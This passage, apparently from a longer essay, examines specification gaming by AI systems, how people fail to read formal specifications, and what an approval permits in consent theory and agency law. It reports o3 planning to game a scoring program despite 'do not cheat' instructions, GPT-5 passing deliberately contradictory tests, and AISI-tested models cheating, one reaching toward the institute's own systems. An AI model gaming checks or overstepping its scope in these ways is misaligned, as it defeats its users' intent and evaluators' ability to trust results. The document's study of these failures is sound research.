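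After o3 produced the plan for the numerical task, METR also asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention. It answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions had matched the user's wishes.

On one task METR then added a sentence or two to the instructions and ran o3 20 times with each version:

| Added to the instructions | Runs in which o3 planned to game the score |
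|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| A request to stick to the kind of solution the task's author had in mind | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| The same request with "reward hack" in place of "cheat" | 70% |
| A statement that the result will help researchers working on Alzheimer's disease, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

Each run accounts for five percentage points here, so the differences between the rows mean little. None of the additions helped much, but they did change how the behaviour should be classified. If the specification is just "get a high score from this program", then o3 gamed it. Once METR added "Please do not cheat", the same behaviour was disobedience because it violated the wording. Most runs still cheated.

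*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) presents programming tasks that no honest solution can pass. It takes existing tasks, each with a written description and automated tests, and alters the tests to contradict the description. In one task, a function has to count certain whole numbers. The correct count for one input is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The instructions give the description priority over the tests, so a model that passes must have violated the description.

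Among these tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of those from real software projects with one altered test, and 54% of those whose tests contradicted one another. It passed only 2.9% of the short self-contained puzzles with one altered test. Letting models submit several times, with feedback after each failure, raised the average pass rate from 80% to 83% on the honest versions of the software tasks and from 33% to 38% on the impossible ones. The effect is modest but in the direction the selection calculation predicts.

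Wording mattered far more in Zhong and colleagues' experiments than in METR's trial. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one. On the larger software tasks, a similar change in the prompt only lowered its cheating rate from 66% to 54%. A plausible reason for the contrast with METR is that the strictest prompt told the model to stop and explain which test was wrong, while METR's additions mostly told it what not to do. Another of Zhong and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. When models could end a task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the software tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

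These models are now old, but newer ones still have the problem. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on hacking exercises in which models had to find a hidden string of characters without leaving a defined scope. Its report, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, counts any out-of-scope or forbidden shortcut as cheating, without separating gaming from disobedience. Every model tested attempted to cheat. In one exercise, which the institute had set up wrongly and was impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems.

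The same act can be gaming for one person and good work for another. Rogero reports that the software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to repair software. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful repairs, the model had looked up a known fix instead of deriving one. The owner of a broken program would be happy with that, but it defeats the purpose for a tester who wants to know whether the model can find a fix by itself, even though the request and the repair are identical.

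The selection calculation implies that more capable systems would game more if nothing else changed, since they can search more widely. The evidence is mixed. Cursor found that more capable models generally gamed more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Zhong and colleagues saw the same pattern, except among Claude models. A third benchmark that Rogero cites, SpecBench, found the opposite. AISI saw no clear trend and suspects that the details of training matter at least as much as ability. The calculation assumes that the share of unwanted behaviours a system considers and how well they score stay fixed, but training can change both.

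### Proofs of the wrong theorem

Mathematics provides unusually clear cases because verification there is close to perfect. In Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs, a small program called the kernel checks every step. A proof that passes this check proves the statement as written. The kernel does not perform validation, which means checking that the statement matches what the mathematician had in mind.

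In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a statement of problem 124 in a catalogue of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem concerns sets of number bases for which the fractions 1/(base − 1) add up to at least 1. Bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number can be made by choosing, for each base, one number whose digits in that base are all 0 or 1, and adding the chosen numbers together.

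Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* sets out two formal versions. In the version that Aristotle proved, the last digit may be 1, so each base can contribute the number 1, which helps to fill small gaps. The other, harder version comes from a 1996 paper by Erdős and three co-authors. It requires each number to end in at least one zero in its base, and the bases to have no common factor. Thomas Bloom, who runs the catalogue, explained in the Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion among Lean users, that the proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder version.

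Whether Aristotle's proof defeats the purpose depends on what Erdős wanted, and he died in 1996, so nobody can ask him. The easy version appeared under his name in two problem collections dated 1997. Bloom thought that Erdős might have meant the hard version and written it down wrongly, but called this pure speculation. The 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it.

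The Lean text, which came from a public collection of mathematical statements in Lean, also had a fault. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper by the collection's maintainers, reports that the statement at first contained an extra hypothesis that nobody had intended. An extra hypothesis weakens a theorem by reducing the cases it covers, but Aristotle's proof happened not to use this one. The mathematical physicist John Baez notes that on Problem 480, Aristotle did exploit an error in the formal statement to find a trivial proof.

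The maintainers have corrected 291 such misstatements. In one, a definition was meant to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. But Lean gives every polynomial a coefficient of zero for each power above its highest, and zero is even, so no polynomial qualified. Any claim about all such polynomials would then have been true simply because there were none. The maintainers also audited a sample of 100 statements and found at least 14 unfaithful to their sources. Seven had shifted in meaning without becoming easier, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended.

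The 3% figure is unlikely to hold for a system that looks for provable statements, because the statements it finds will not be a typical sample. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems that the catalogue listed as open. Of the 200 candidate answers that experts could grade, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those answered the question Erdős had intended. The other 50 (79% of the correct answers) were mathematically meaningless, often because the misread problem had a trivial solution. The 3% and 79% figures are not directly comparable, because they come from different material and Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Still, a higher rate is to be expected when problems have resisted solution for decades and the misstated ones are the easiest to solve.

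A task's wording can miss its author's intent even when it is copied exactly. For problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial problem that the catalogue had transcribed accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but outside experts then pointed out that Erdős's own wording was flawed. Exact copying also preserves ordinary ambiguity. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe a problem about the "density" of a set of numbers, a word with several technical meanings. An AI prover refuted the claim under one reading and proved it under another, and the claim remains open under a third.

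The maintainers of the Lean collection deliberately look for such flaws by regularly running automated provers on their statements. When people inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs, they mostly find mistakes in the statements. An office could do something similar by asking a second assistant for the worst way to satisfy clauses (a) and (b). It also helps if the statement exists before the solver starts. OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up. Its Lean version used the formal statement already in the collection, with only technical adaptations, so OpenAI could not have shaped the statement to fit its proof.

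### Whether understanding intent is enough

One could argue that these problems only affect systems that take words literally. A colleague asked to "tidy the folder" does not empty it. On this view, an AI system that understands people as well as a colleague does can fill in what the text omits, so approvers can stop trying to write exact specifications.

The reply is right about some cases. Most of Aletheia's misreadings arose because nobody had told it the conventions on Bloom's website, and it would probably have made fewer if it had known them. A model also needs some grasp of intent to notice that a test contradicts a description and to flag the conflict, as GPT-5 often did when it had the option.

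But o3 could say that its plan went against the user's intention, and it had still produced the plan. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against what their users intended. Rogero also cites an experiment by OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research in which o3 favoured the preferences of the program grading it over conflicting human instructions, and did so more as training went on. In terms of the selection calculation, understanding lets a system tell wanted behaviours from unwanted ones, but the score still determines which it carries out. That understanding therefore protects the approver only if it affects which behaviour is chosen.

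When AISI asked models about their own cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI acknowledges that some may have misunderstood the rules, and an approver cannot easily tell a real misunderstanding from an excuse.

Even a system that understands its user and cares about what she wants would still need evidence of what that is. For problem 124, the specialists who know Erdős's work best could not settle what he meant. The worker's assistant is better placed because it can ask her. It could safely guess that she wants to keep her originals, but not that she keeps two copies of a signed form on purpose. If it acted on its own understanding without first showing her a written specification, she could not correct the mistake before the second copy was gone. An assistant that understands her intent well lets her leave out what any colleague would know without being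 told. She still has to write down the limits that are peculiar to her and those whose breach she could not undo. The response of o3 to "Please do not cheat" suggests that the second kind need stronger enforcement than a written instruction.

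## Whether people can tell what a formal specification allows

Writing clause (b) in a formal language would give it exactly one meaning, but this helps the worker only if she can tell what that meaning lets the assistant do. The designer's defence also depends on the worker's understanding, because P1 is the claim that she approved the specification "with understanding". Several research groups have tested such understanding by giving people formal specifications and asking them what the specifications permit.

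The results now matter to more people because language models can write the formulas. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) studies such models and warns that checking a formula against the intended meaning is "nontrivial without formal methods expertise", meaning expertise in mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems.

### Always, eventually, until

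Many of the experiments use temporal logic, a notation for what must be true over time. Its commonest form, linear temporal logic (LTL), has four main operators:

| Operator | Meaning | In the receipts example |
|---|---|---|
| always x | x is true now and at every later moment | always (payslips closed) |
| eventually x | x is true at least once, now or later | eventually (receipts sent) |
| next x | x is true at the next step | next (folder open) |
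| x until y | y becomes true at some point, and x is true up to then | (originals kept) until (accountant confirms) |

Signal temporal logic, which roboticists use to constrain movement, adds time limits and measured quantities such as distance. It writes "always" as G and "eventually" as F. Suppose a robot has to reach a goal within 30 steps and never come within one square of an opponent:

G[0,30] (distance > 1) and F[0,30] (at goal)

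The formula requires the robot to be more than one square from every opponent at each step from 0 to 30, and to be at the goal at some step from 0 to 30. If someone changes the first 30 to 20, the formula looks almost the same, and every route that satisfied the original still satisfies it. But the changed formula also allows a route that passes right next to an opponent at step 21, which loses the game.

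### Capture the flag

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave 62 adults problems of this kind. Each problem showed the starting position in a game of capture the flag on a grid, with a specification for the blue team's movements. To win, blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who stood still. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. They could answer that the specification was valid, invalid because no plan could meet it, or invalid because it let blue lose. Each person judged 30 of the 60 cases after a tutorial with practice questions, and earned money for correct answers.

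Participants averaged 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Choosing at random among the three answers would give 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%.

Participants were biased towards judging a specification valid. They were right more often than wrong when it was valid, but wrong more often than right when it let blue lose, by a large margin in both cases. This bias is especially harmful in an approver because it lets through the specifications that approval is supposed to stop.

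The researchers presented the specifications as raw formulas, indented text with English words in place of the symbols, and decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the text, but the format had no detectable effect on accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main obstacle.

People who knew more about formal methods scored somewhat higher, with a correlation of 0.28. But the 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods were very confident both when they were right and when they were wrong. The other 49 were more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice. Asking an approver how sure she is would therefore reveal little about whether she has understood the specification.

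Siu and colleagues also searched research published from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 papers claiming that people could interpret temporal logic specifications. None of the 25 had tested this on anyone other than its authors. Some newer work collects ratings instead. For *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated from 1 to 5 how well specifications helped a reader understand a program. If confidence is as poor a guide to understanding here as it was in the flag game, a high rating doesn't show that the students understood the specifications.

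### Drawing the routes

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a second paper, *STL*, tried to improve people's judgement by making them work through examples. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications, this time only as valid or invalid, for a robot that had to reach a goal within 30 steps without getting too close to an opponent. Before answering, two groups had to draw routes that met the specification, either three winning routes for "valid" or one losing route for "invalid". For one of these groups, software checked that each route met the specification. A control group answered without drawing routes.

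| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Draw routes, unchecked | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Draw routes, checked by software | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65% ± 15%. Drawing routes took about twice as long, but the three groups' scores did not differ significantly. The averages exclude four people who took part in a separate think-aloud test and eight who had given up, in the researchers' judgment. Excluding those eight probably makes the scores higher than ordinary users would get.

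It would be a mistake to read the rise from 45% to 65% as progress, because guessing between two answers gives 50% instead of 33%. One rough correction assumes that people either know an answer or guess evenly. The share they know is then (score − chance) / (1 − chance):

- Siu and colleagues: (0.45 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.18
- Hurley and colleagues: (0.65 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.30

This reduces the gap from 20 points to 12, but Siu's participants did not guess evenly, and the two experiments also used different games, specifications and rules for excluding people. Participants did poorly in both, but the results can't show which group understood more.

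Hurley and colleagues did not find the bias towards "valid" either. In their data, a specification's validity did not significantly predict whether people judged it correctly. Part of the bias in the flag game may have come from its scoring, since someone who saw that a specification was invalid could still pick the wrong reason and get no credit. But the bias also appears in experiments with only two possible answers. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which people said whether a sequence of events satisfied a formula, and again found that people did worse when the right answer was no.

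### Misreading a single sentence

The earlier study was *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022). It began after two of the researchers attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL. Neither the speaker nor the audience, some of whom knew LTL, noticed.

Greenman and colleagues asked students on a logic course, and researchers who had used LTL, to translate short LTL formulas into English. The students got 23% wrong in one round and 24% in another, and the researchers got 15% wrong. Both groups did worse at writing formulas from English sentences, where the students got 47% wrong in both rounds and the researchers got 28% wrong. An approver mainly reads specifications, so the error rates for translating formulas into English are more relevant to her, although these formulas were only a line long.

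One common mistake was to read an "always" into a formula that did not contain one. In LTL, "payslips closed" on its own applies only to the first moment, so an approver who reads it as a permanent ban has allowed the assistant to open every payslip from the second step onwards. Students also misread "until". In English, "keep the originals until the accountant confirms" leaves open whether the accountant ever will, but the LTL version requires that the accountant eventually confirm. About half of the students in one round missed this.

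Expertise reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them. In the 1990s, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot tested 120 people trained in Z, a mathematical notation for specifying software (*Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*). One problem had a rule that if the coolant in a reactor is too hot, the status report is not "OK". Participants learned that the status was not "OK" and had to say what followed about the temperature. Nothing follows, because the status could be not "OK" for another reason. On some problems of this form, up to 45% of participants drew a conclusion anyway. Across the experiment on if-then rules, people were right 79% of the time when the rules were about colours and shapes and 90% when they were about realistic systems. In a pilot study, every participant made the same mistake in translating one piece of Z into English, so a second reader would probably not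 have caught it.

The direction of a rule also mattered. Given the rule "if the missile is not at its target, it reports a miss", a reader who learns that the missile reported a hit has to reason backwards to conclude that it was at its target. Vinter and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their results, and it predicts that an expert will fail to draw this conclusion 4.4% of the time and a novice about 21%. If the rule instead reads "if the missile reports a hit, it is at its target", the predictions fall to 0.5% and 2.9%, even though the two rules are logically equivalent. The model explained only 18% of the variation in the answers, so these figures are rough. Still, they suggest that stating a rule in the direction the reader will use it may help more than replacing its symbols with words.

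The most encouraging results come from *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, in which Henkel, Hauff and colleagues tested a language made of fixed English sentence patterns, each with an exact formal meaning. One pattern requires S to be true no more than a second after R is. The 36 participants whose answers they analysed were mostly computer scientists and requirements engineers. They looked at diagrams showing when R and S were true, and said whether each diagram met the requirement. The 26 with no training in the language were right 75% of the time, and the ten with some training were right 79% of the time. For the simplest pattern, "it is always the case that R holds", 99% of answers were right. The researchers had deliberately included many difficult cases, and concluded that people without training could understand the patterns that industry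 uses most.

Participants did much worse on some ordinary-looking phrases. "Once R becomes satisfied" does not apply when R is true from the start, but only 11% to 17% of participants answered such cases correctly. "If R holds, then S holds as well" allows S to hold without R, yet 36% saw this as a violation. The language's designers had also accidentally used "holds after at most" in two ways. In one pattern the condition then had to stay true, while in another it only had to be true for a moment. An approver who correctly learned the phrase from one clause could therefore misread it in the next.

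Henkel and colleagues asked about one behaviour at a time, but an approver is responsible for everything the text allows. If she judges each behaviour correctly 79% of the time, and her errors are independent, she will judge ten behaviours without a mistake about 9% of the time. At 99% accuracy, the figure rises to 90%. Familiar sentences can therefore help an approver considerably, as long as the behaviours that matter are not among the difficult cases.

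### Programmers reading assertions

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) have since found the bias towards approval in another notation. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, they tested 86 Python programmers on assertions generated by a language model. These assertions were checks, written as code, on a program's output. Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases, and more experienced programmers were no more accurate.

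A plain-English comment beside each assertion did not help overall. When a comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, people were less accurate than with an exact comment and more confident than with no comment. An approver who reads an assistant's summary instead of its specification could face the same problem.

These rates suggest that a reader's approval may do little to reduce the share of wrong assertions. If 10% of generated assertions were wrong, programmers would accept 74% of the right ones and 51% of the wrong ones, so about 7% of the assertions they accepted would still be wrong. They would also reject about a quarter of the right ones. The experiment used equal numbers of right and wrong assertions, and people might behave differently if errors were rare, perhaps by checking less carefully.

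Even the 74% overstates what an approver would learn. Kaufman and colleagues called an assertion correct if it never rejected a right output, so a correct assertion could still be incomplete in Lahiri's sense. One of their assertions was incomplete in the same way as Lahiri's Dafny example, since a function that always returned an empty list would pass it. Of the programmers who saw it, 92% rightly called it correct. The programmers also rated how completely each assertion described the function's behaviour, but their ratings correlated at only 0.18 with a measure of how many bugs the assertion could catch.

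### One good example

A specification is safe only if every behaviour it permits is acceptable, so one bad behaviour refutes it, however many good ones a reader finds. Readers often seem to look for good behaviours instead of bad ones. Siu and colleagues suggest that their participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. For the altered robot formula, a safe route to the goal comes to mind at once, and nothing about that route would prompt a reader to think about step 21.

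The routes people drew in Hurley and colleagues' study support this explanation. In the group whose routes the software did not check, 34% of the routes failed to meet the specification. When a specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn routes that met it than people who answered correctly. They had understood the formula well enough to draw routes that met it, and took those routes as proof that it was valid. Some people who correctly answered "invalid" had drawn a losing route that the specification did not allow, so the route did not justify their answer.

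Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud. Most of those who judged an assertion incorrect had worked through a counterexample, but usually to confirm a suspicion they already had, so a reader who suspects nothing has little reason to spend time on one. In the main experiment, people took 123 seconds on average to catch an incorrect assertion and 97 to accept one.

One participant in the robot experiment read the specification in a better way, by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, then checking whether the specification would stop it. This tests whether the robot can do harm while obeying the text, rather than whether it can do the job. An approver could ask the same about clause (b) and would soon think of the empty folder. It is much less clear that people would keep this up through twenty clauses, which is one reason to have software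 look for counterexamples.

*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports a result that fits the same explanation, although it seems to contradict the findings above. People with no training in logic used a guided interface to write and interpret queries in a form of LTL, and their success rate was significantly above the researchers' threshold on every question. But a query describes behaviour the user wants to see, so one matching example answers it, whereas approving a specification requires the user to check that it allows no bad behaviour. Some participants also had difficulty with constraints like those that set the limits in a task specification. One question that caused difficulty had options with plausible start and end states, and only the constraint distinguished them.

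### Toy games and real specifications

These results may not apply to real work, because the experiments used artificial tasks and, in the two robot games, mostly novices. Participants had never seen the games before and lost only a little money if they were wrong. A worker who approves the handling of her own receipts knows the folder and cares what happens to it. Even the formal-methods experts may have had little practice checking specifications by hand, because their usual work does not involve it. Siu and colleagues decline to apply their accuracy figures to people who validate real robots.

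Knowledge of the subject may well help, but it doesn't prevent every error. In Vinter's experiment on if-then rules, participants did better with realistic material, but in his team's other experiments, people often did better with abstract material. When the material is realistic, readers can end up answering from what they know about reactors or libraries instead of from the text. The misstated theorems in the Lean collection were written by people who knew both the notation and the subject.

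Neither robot study found that longer or more deeply nested specifications were significantly harder to judge, although Siu and colleagues saw a slight trend in that direction. The experiments therefore give only weak support to the usual reply that people should do even worse with real specifications because they are longer. Siu and colleagues tested formulas with 17 to 49 symbols, and Hurley and colleagues tested formulas with 43 to 97, so specifications much longer than these remain untested.

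A stronger reply is that the games made the approver's job easier in other ways. The researchers told participants exactly what counted as winning, so R was complete and written down. The opponents stood still and the map was accurate, so W was true. Participants only had to work out whether S guaranteed R, and they often got that wrong. The worker has to work that out too, and must also notice that she never mentioned the payslips and that a colleague's tickets are in his inbox.

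When a specification is a few short, familiar sentences, the approver could plausibly say what each one requires. The designer's defence also depends on the approver knowing what the sentences together allow a system to do. These experiments give no reason to presume that she knows this, even if she is an expert and says she is sure.

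## Whether approving a specification approves everything it permits

Suppose the worker understands every word of clauses (a) and (b). Under P3, anyone who understands and approves a specification approves everything it permits, so she has approved emptying her folder. Hardly anyone would accept that, but there are serious reasons for P3 that any replacement has to respect.

An approval that covered only the actions it named would be nearly useless, since people delegate so that someone else will settle the details. Others also need to be able to rely on an approval after the approver has changed her mind. DeMott explains in *Defining agency and its scope* (2015) that when one person negotiates for another, consent given in advance still binds the person who gave it to any deal within its scope, even if that person would by then rather not be bound. It would also be unfair to let the approver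 disown every result she disliked, because she had the text in front of her and could have changed it. She would keep the benefits of delegating and leave the risks to others.

So an approval has to extend past what it names. It doesn't follow that it extends to everything the text permits.

### Agreeing under a description

The main objection to P3 is the opacity of consent. The philosopher O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, calls consent a propositional attitude, meaning that people direct it at a statement, as they do a belief or a hope. Someone who agrees to a statement describing an action has not automatically agreed to what the statement logically implies, to what the action will cause, or to more specific descriptions of the action. The last of these matters most for the receipts, because emptying the folder is one specific way to make clause (b) true.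 The clause does not imply that the folder will be empty, or cause it to be.

O'Neill, in *Some limits of informed consent*, illustrates the point with a scandal at Alder Hey, a children's hospital in Liverpool. Some parents who had agreed to the removal of tissue from their children's bodies later objected that they had not agreed to the removal of organs. Organs consist of tissue, but O'Neill concludes that the parents were right as a point of logic.

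This argument may prove too much. If consent never passes from one description to another, the worker hasn't consented to an email with the receipts in alphabetical order either. O'Neill partly accepts this. She thinks people consent to rather little, so an appeal to consent can't justify much. She also rejects the usual reply that people tacitly consent to whatever they don't object to. She thinks this would count people as consenting to nearly everything, when their silence may only mean that they failed to notice something or were too tired to argue. The designer's defence relies on a similar assumption if "S permits it" just means that no clause forbids it.

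O'Neill takes the purpose of consent to be assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced the person. More detail doesn't always provide that assurance, and too much can defeat it. She therefore recommends a limited amount of accurate information, an easy way to get more, and an easy way to withdraw consent. The worker might see "14 duplicates to delete", open the list if she wished, and restore any file later. Some consent can't be withdrawn after the fact, and O'Neill gives the example of an appendix that a surgeon has already removed. Similarly, the worker can't take back an email once the assistant has sent it to the accountant, or restore a deleted file if the assistant skipped the recycle bin.

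O'Neill later developed her account with Neil Manson in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* draws on their view that consent waives ethical requirements in limited ways and particular contexts. For approvals, this suggests starting from the protections the worker already has. Other people ordinarily may not destroy her records or read her payslips, and her approval waives some of these protections for one errand. The designer would then have to show that she had waived the protection of her originals, and pointing out that no clause mentioned them would not be enough.

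### Known, foreseeable, necessary

Several principles fall between P3 and the view that an approval covers only what it names. An approval might cover the consequences the approver knows will follow, those a reasonable person in her position could foresee, or the means necessary to the approved task. These principles lead to different conclusions about the receipts.

| What the assistant does | Known consequences | Foreseeable consequences | Necessary means |
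|---|---|---|---|
| Emails a colleague's taxi receipt that she has never seen | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Sends two emails when one would do | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Opens payslips while looking for receipts | Not covered | Arguable | Not covered |
| Empties the folder | Not covered | Depends on whose foresight counts | Not covered |

Limiting approval to known consequences protects the payslips and the originals, but it leaves out the taxi receipt, which was part of the point of the errand. It also oddly implies that the less she reads, the less she approves. Knowing that the text permits something isn't always enough for approval either. Suppose she spots the loophole in clause (b) and approves the text anyway, because she thinks no sensible assistant would use it. She has knowingly taken a risk, but she hasn't agreed to lose her receipts. P3 is therefore doubtful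 even for an approver who knows everything the text allows.

Foreseeability gives the right answer for the taxi receipt but is harder to apply to the folder. An engineer who has heard about the boat that circled for points would foresee the empty folder at once, but most office workers would not. As such stories spread, a reasonable worker could foresee more of these results, so under this test she would be approving more specification gaming just because it had become well known. Foreseeability is a sensible test of who should have taken precautions, but not of what someone approved, since a person who leaves a bicycle unlocked can foresee the theft without agreeing to it.

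The principle of necessary means works best. The assistant must read the receipts and send mail, but it doesn't need to read payslips or delete originals. Taken strictly, the principle excludes harmless choices such as splitting the attachments between two emails, because neither one email nor two is necessary. It can also include too much. If the accountant used to work for the firm and his address appears only on an old payslip, opening that payslip is necessary, but the worker might prefer to phone him. An approver who dislikes the only available means can always abandon the task. A designer can also make broad access necessary by building an assistant that can't ask for anything narrower than /finance.

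Under a better principle, approval would cover necessary means and ordinary details, but not means that the assistant has reason to think the worker would refuse. The principle would then need a definition of what counts as such a reason.

### Intention or evidence

Dougherty (2021), in *The Scope of Consent*, asks which principle determines the actions a person permits by consenting. The obvious candidate is the person's intention. Alexander, Hurd and Westen, in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, argue that consent is a mental attitude and can change what others may do even if nobody hears of it. If so, it is natural to think that the attitude also determines the scope of the consent. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, explains that this view is appealing because it gives people control over what others may do to them. A rival account also requires the other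 person to have correctly understood what the consenter meant to permit.

Dougherty rejects both accounts, mainly because of cases where the consenter is mistaken. In Woodard's version, someone lends a friend a summer home and says, "Please, bring your dog!" The owner has a golden retriever in mind, but the friend's dog is a Labrador. The owner never intended to allow a Labrador, and may even have privately wanted to keep Labradors out, yet the friend is surely permitted to bring the dog.

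Dougherty therefore holds that consent covers an action if the evidence sufficiently supports reading the consenter as intending the consent to apply to that action. The evidence includes conventions, context and past dealings, but only where both people must reasonably accept that it bears on the question. It also includes whatever the person receiving consent had a duty to find out, perhaps by asking. How strong the evidence must be depends partly on the consequences of a misunderstanding.

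On this account the empty folder is an easy case, because everything an assistant could know about offices counts against reading the approval that way. The signed form is a harder case. The worker keeps it in duplicate and took clause (b) to cover only accidental copies. If her intention determines the scope of her approval, she never permitted deleting the second copy. On Dougherty's account she may have permitted it, because the words were plain and she chose to approve them. But the assistant probably had to ask her before relying on those words, because asking would have taken a few seconds and the deletion might be permanent.

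Woodard doubts that the examples refute the intention account. Its defenders could say that such cases involve no consent, but that the other person is not to blame for acting on what looked like consent. The worker would then not have permitted the deletion, though a careful assistant's maker might have done nothing wrong. Woodard also finds Dougherty's principle hard to use, since people in a dispute will disagree about what was reasonable and how much was at stake. This is a serious problem for a designer who must decide in advance when an assistant should stop and ask. But no plausible version of either account supports P3, because permission depends on what the worker wanted to permit under the intention account, and on what others had good reason to think she wanted to permit under the evidential account.

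### Why logic does not extend a permission

Deontic logic, the study of reasoning about obligation and permission, shows the flaw in defending P3 on the principle that whoever permits something permits whatever follows from it. A defender of P3 could try to use this logical principle to avoid questions about intention and evidence.

The oldest warning is Ross's paradox, which Alf Ross published in 1941. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* traces it to a rule called inheritance, under which an obligatory act makes everything it logically implies obligatory too. If you ought to mail a letter, it follows that you ought to mail it or burn it, and you could apparently meet the second obligation by burning it. Some logicians reply that the conclusion only sounds wrong because nobody would say something so weak when they knew the letter had to be mailed. Other logicians reject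 the inheritance rule.

Permissions create a worse problem. The philosopher G. H. von Wright observed that someone who says "you may work or relax" normally permits each of the two and leaves the choice to the listener. Logicians call this free-choice permission. Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, show that together with inheritance it makes everything permissible as soon as anything is. In the receipts example:

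1. The assistant may email the receipts.
2. So it may email the receipts or delete the payslips (by inheritance).
3. So it may delete the payslips (by free choice).

Governatori and Rotolo drop inheritance and restrict free choice to options that no rule forbids. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) shows why the restriction is needed with the example of someone who may work or relax or not pay the bill, but who also ought to pay it. Unrestricted free choice would permit that person not to pay.

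These repairs would still let the assistant delete the receipts. Suppose the worker has permitted the assistant to make sure that no two files are identical. That condition is logically equivalent to saying that either no two files are identical and the folder is empty, or no two files are identical and the folder is not empty. By free choice, the assistant may pick the empty folder unless a rule forbids it, and nobody wrote such a rule. To block this step, a logician has to stop treating logically equivalent descriptions as interchangeable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some recent work on obligation and permission does this. O'Neill had already said that consent does not carry over even between logically equivalent statements.

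### When one person acts for another

Courts have long had to decide how much an instruction authorizes. In law, an agent is a person who acts for another person, the principal. DeMott and Tan (2025) describe a relationship in which the principal agrees that the agent may affect the principal's legal position, subject to the principal's control. A software assistant is not a person, so agency law applies to it only by analogy, but that law directly addresses the worker's problem.

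The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains an influential statement of the US rules. An agent has actual authority to do something if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants it. Authority can be express or implied. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a law-school text, explains that implied authority covers acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. An agent sent across the country with a package may buy petrol at the principal's expense. An agent asked to repair the brakes does not need separate permission to turn a wrench, but has no authority to open a laboratory for new braking technology. Under these rules, the two emails are authorised as incidental acts, while authority for the unwelcome payslip depends on what the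 agent reasonably believed the principal wanted.

The casebook's real example is *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina* (2018). A lawyer helping a client with tax and estate planning signed a hospital admission form that included an agreement to arbitrate disputes. The court held that the lawyer had no authority to do so.

If an agent knows what the principal means by an instruction, that meaning governs, even if a stranger would read the words differently. The AI system o3 planned to exploit a scoring program and, when asked, said that the plan went against the user's intention. A human agent who believed that would have had no actual authority to carry it out. Authority also ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If the worker has set a standing rule that lets the assistant email receipts to the accountant, and the accountant then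 joins a competitor, a human assistant would have to stop even though nobody had cancelled the rule.

Agency law has a stricter standard for consent to disloyal acts, such as using the principal's confidential information for someone else's benefit. The principal must consent to a specific act, or to a specified type of act that could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship, and the agent must first disclose the material facts. DeMott contrasts this with an ordinary agreement, which can bind people to outcomes they never fully specified. She also denies that agreeing to an agency relationship means being willing to be affected by everything the other person may do, which is very close to denying P3.

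The test of reasonable belief protects principals from acts they gave nobody reason to think they wanted. It also protects agents who make honest, sensible mistakes, so the principal bears some of the loss when a reasonable agent misreads an instruction. The test makes results harder to predict, because a court has to reconstruct what the agent knew at the time.

### Signatures and small print

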